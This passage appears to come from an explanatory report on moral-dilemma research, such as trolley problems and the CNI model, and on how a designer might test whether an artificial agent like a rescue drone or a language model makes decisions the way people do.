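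Participants also answered traditional dilemmas about human victims, and these answers didn't predict what they did in the real mouse case. The change from humans to mice can't fully explain this, because people who preferred outcome-based reasoning were more likely to say they would divert the shock in the hypothetical mouse case, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*. Refusals in the real case may also have been hard to predict because there were so few.

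BPS's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour* reports that, among people who pressed the button, those who had earlier favoured utilitarian answers to hypothetical dilemmas pressed it sooner and felt less doubt and discomfort. So hypothetical answers may better predict how hard a person will find a choice than which option they will take.

A later study used human victims. As Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* explains, hundreds of participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas, including one about bombing a terrorist hideout near a kindergarten. Two weeks later they came to a laboratory and chose between letting two people receive a painful electric shock and shocking a third person instead. The people at risk were working with the researchers. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that the hypothetical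 answers moderately predicted what participants did. Neither participants' physical closeness to the people at risk nor those people's gender had a significant effect.

The result about closeness is surprising, because having to push a man seems to be part of what makes the footbridge case so hard. But giving a shock that does no lasting harm may repel people less than killing does, so a designer shouldn't remove an agent's aversion to direct violence because of this study.

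Participants faced the same choice twice, and about a third of them switched, mainly to share the harm fairly. An agent that randomly chose one particular option with 79% probability each time would also switch about a third of the time, but not out of concern for fairness. The designer could distinguish the two by putting different people at risk in the second choice. Someone who wants to share the harm fairly would then have less reason to switch, but the random agent would switch just as often.

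The setting of a dilemma affects people's judgments even when no one is really at risk. Earlier research found that people judge a trolley case differently depending on the role of the person who has to act. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the problem to a more familiar setting, and the difference reversed. An agent that had learned the role effect from trolley cases would have predicted it in the wrong direction in the familiar setting.

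CNI scores may also predict real conduct. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes two studies in which Americans predicted 70 coin tosses and reported their own results, so they could lie to win more. In one study the three best performers each won $50, and in the other every correct prediction earned ten cents for charity. People who were more sensitive to norms were less dishonest in both. People who were more sensitive to consequences were not more willing to lie for charity, although the researchers had expected them to be. A designer who wants to predict behaviour outside the test might therefore check N with particular care.

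### Which people the agent should match

Human scores differ greatly between samples. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?*, a study in China, estimated C at 0.12, N at 0.25 and I at 0.45. These values imply that people would act in 48%, 36%, 70% and 58% of cases in the four versions, in the order of the table above. In the British experiments on thinking about reasons, N was between 0.40 and 0.67. The studies differed in more than country, since the Chinese one deliberately recruited people with signs of internet addiction, who had an N of 0.20, compared with 0.36 for the control group.

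The Chinese study also asked participants what they would do, and this question gives different results from asking what is acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* combined the studies that compared the two questions. When people said what they would do, they were less sensitive to norms (r = −0.15) and more inclined towards inaction (r = 0.22), while their sensitivity to consequences was the same. In a standard dilemma these differences tend to cancel out, because caring less about the norm makes people more likely to choose the sacrifice, while preferring inaction makes them less likely to. Since an agent has to act, its designer should compare its decisions with what people say they would do, or preferably with what they actually do.

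According to ELTE's *Would you sacrifice a human to save five others?*, more than 27,000 people took part in the 45-country comparison of the switch and the footbridge. An agent for use in any of those countries should probably be more willing to accept the sacrifice at the switch than at the footbridge. How often it should accept either sacrifice is less clear, because acceptance varies between cultures. People from a remote valley in Papua, for example, accepted fewer sacrifices than Canadians did.

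Two studies have used the CNI model to compare countries. In both, Japanese participants preferred inaction more than Americans did. The first study also found Japanese participants less sensitive to consequences than Americans, but not less sensitive to norms. The second found no reliable difference between Japanese and Americans in sensitivity to consequences, but it found Americans more sensitive to norms than Japanese or Chinese participants. The first study's measurements didn't support its hypothesis that the results would depend on whether people see themselves as independent or as part of a group.

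Chinese participants in the second study were no more inclined towards inaction than Americans. This is hard to reconcile with the tests of psychological value theory, where explaining choices in China required a much larger bias towards doing nothing than explaining choices in Britain. The dilemmas were different, and the CNI study compared Chinese students with American online workers, so neither result is a safe basis for a country-specific setting. A designer who wants the drone to decide as people in Japan do should survey people there using dilemmas about drones.

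Differences within a country can matter just as much. Across the available CNI studies, women were considerably more sensitive to norms than men (r = 0.50, with a plausible range of 0.12 to 0.76) and more inclined towards inaction (r = 0.27). Liberals were only slightly more sensitive to consequences than conservatives (r ≈ 0.12). If two-thirds of the comparison group are women, the agent may seem too insensitive to norms simply because of the group's gender balance.

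### Testing a language model

If a language model makes the agent's decisions, the designer has to test the prompt as well as the model, because Levine and colleagues found that the prompt can greatly affect how a model handles hard cases. A model can share a human bias, such as the tendency to blame driverless cars, but that doesn't show that it would match people on a new dilemma, or match any particular person.

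One simple check is to reverse the question, asking on some runs whether to give the student the drug and on others whether to withhold it. A model that always answered "no" would appear never to act under the first wording and always to act under the second. If the designer used only the first wording, the CNI model would score this preference for the word "no" as an extreme preference for inaction. The researchers who hurried students through dilemmas used a similar check.

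For other changes in wording, the standard is how people react to them. In four British experiments, participants were less sensitive to consequences when the dilemma said that something "might" happen than when it said that it "will". An agent meant to decide as people do should therefore give less weight to uncertain outcomes. But reading a dilemma in a foreign language makes almost no difference. *Beyond Trolleyology* combined studies of Polish, German, English and Iranian bilinguals and found correlations between −0.06 and 0.02 between using a foreign language and the three scores.

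A model whose answers changed when the designer translated a dilemma would therefore behave unlike a bilingual person. But it might have learned different norms from the texts in each language, and the change would then be more like a difference between countries. The designer could distinguish these explanations by stating in every translation where the events take place. If the answers still changed, the language itself would be the likely cause.

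A language model's training data may also include published dilemmas and discussions of how people answer them. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* offers dilemmas based on historical events, which participants found more realistic and engaging than trolley cases. These dilemmas work well for testing people, but a model may recognise the event and repeat what actually happened. The designer should write new stories with the same structure, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes, because a pass applies only to the version tested.

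### A test plan for the rescue drone

The drone's designer should first set aside some dilemmas that were not used to build it. These should be whole stories, because a fourth version of the quarantine story is hardly new if the other three helped to set the drone's weights. Some should involve things the earlier stories left out, such as a promise to a relative, and some should offer a third option, such as dropping a blanket to the walker.

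The designer also has to know how much disagreement to expect by chance. If 100 people each answer once and 44% would divert, that figure could easily be five points off, so a drone that diverts on 48% of its runs may match them perfectly. The designer can set a practical standard by splitting the people into two random groups and measuring how well one group's answers predict the other's, since the drone can't be expected to do better than that.

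If the drone is supposed to represent different people, for example in a training simulator, it needs to match how much they vary as well as their average. Suppose half of a group divert in 80% of cases like this one and the other half in 8%, so the average is 44%. If each person answers 12 such cases, individual percentages will typically differ from the average by about 37 points. If every simulated person instead diverted 44% of the time, the typical difference would be only 14 points.

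If the drone is supposed to act for a particular person, the designer should fit it to some of her answers and hold out the rest for testing. It should predict the held-out answers better than a rule that always gives the most popular answer. Where 70% of people would divert, that rule is right 70% of the time, so a drone that is right 72% of the time has learned little about her.

Next, the designer should change the stakes. The table shows what the drone's invented weights predict as the number of people higher up the mountain varies. The predictions use the accumulation model from the previous section, with a starting point midway between the boundaries.

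| People higher up the mountain | Chance of diverting | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.60 |

If 65% of people would divert for three but hardly any more would for six, the drone has the wrong rule, even though it matches them at three. Each person should answer for several numbers, because the average might rise smoothly even if each person has a sharp cut-off, with one willing to break the promise for two people and another only for five. The designer should also vary how likely the walker is to die, since people give less weight to outcomes that only might happen.

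Decision times matter only for the simulator, where trainees should see the drone hesitate as a person would. The working drone should decide as quickly as it safely can. The times in the table have no fixed unit, so the designer should test whether people's times follow the same pattern, after allowing for the time they need to read and press a key. People should be slowest when two or three others are stranded and clearly faster when there are six. If the drone's starting point leans towards keeping its promise, people should also be quicker to return than to divert. If they aren't, the lean probably belongs in the weights instead of the starting point.

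Some tests should have real consequences. The designer can't put anyone in danger, but participants could control a simulated drone whose choices cost other people small sums of money. If participants break promises more often when the money is real, the agent should follow the choices they made with real money, though choices about small losses may still be a poor guide to choices about lives.

Finally, the designer should test what happens when the facts change after the choice. One group of people would send the drone to the three, then learn that only one of them is alive and decide whether to turn back. A second group would get the same news and face the same decision, but somebody else would have sent the drone. If 73% of the second group turned back but only 58% of the first, having made the choice themselves would seem to make people less willing to switch. In the previous section,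 the drone reproduced that gap when its starting point moved from 1.0 to 1.3.

A third group would make the choice and then hear something irrelevant, such as a change in the weather back at the base. Some may switch anyway, because they were torn to begin with and are now considering the question again. The simulator should copy that, but the working drone should ignore the weather report and keep to its original choice.
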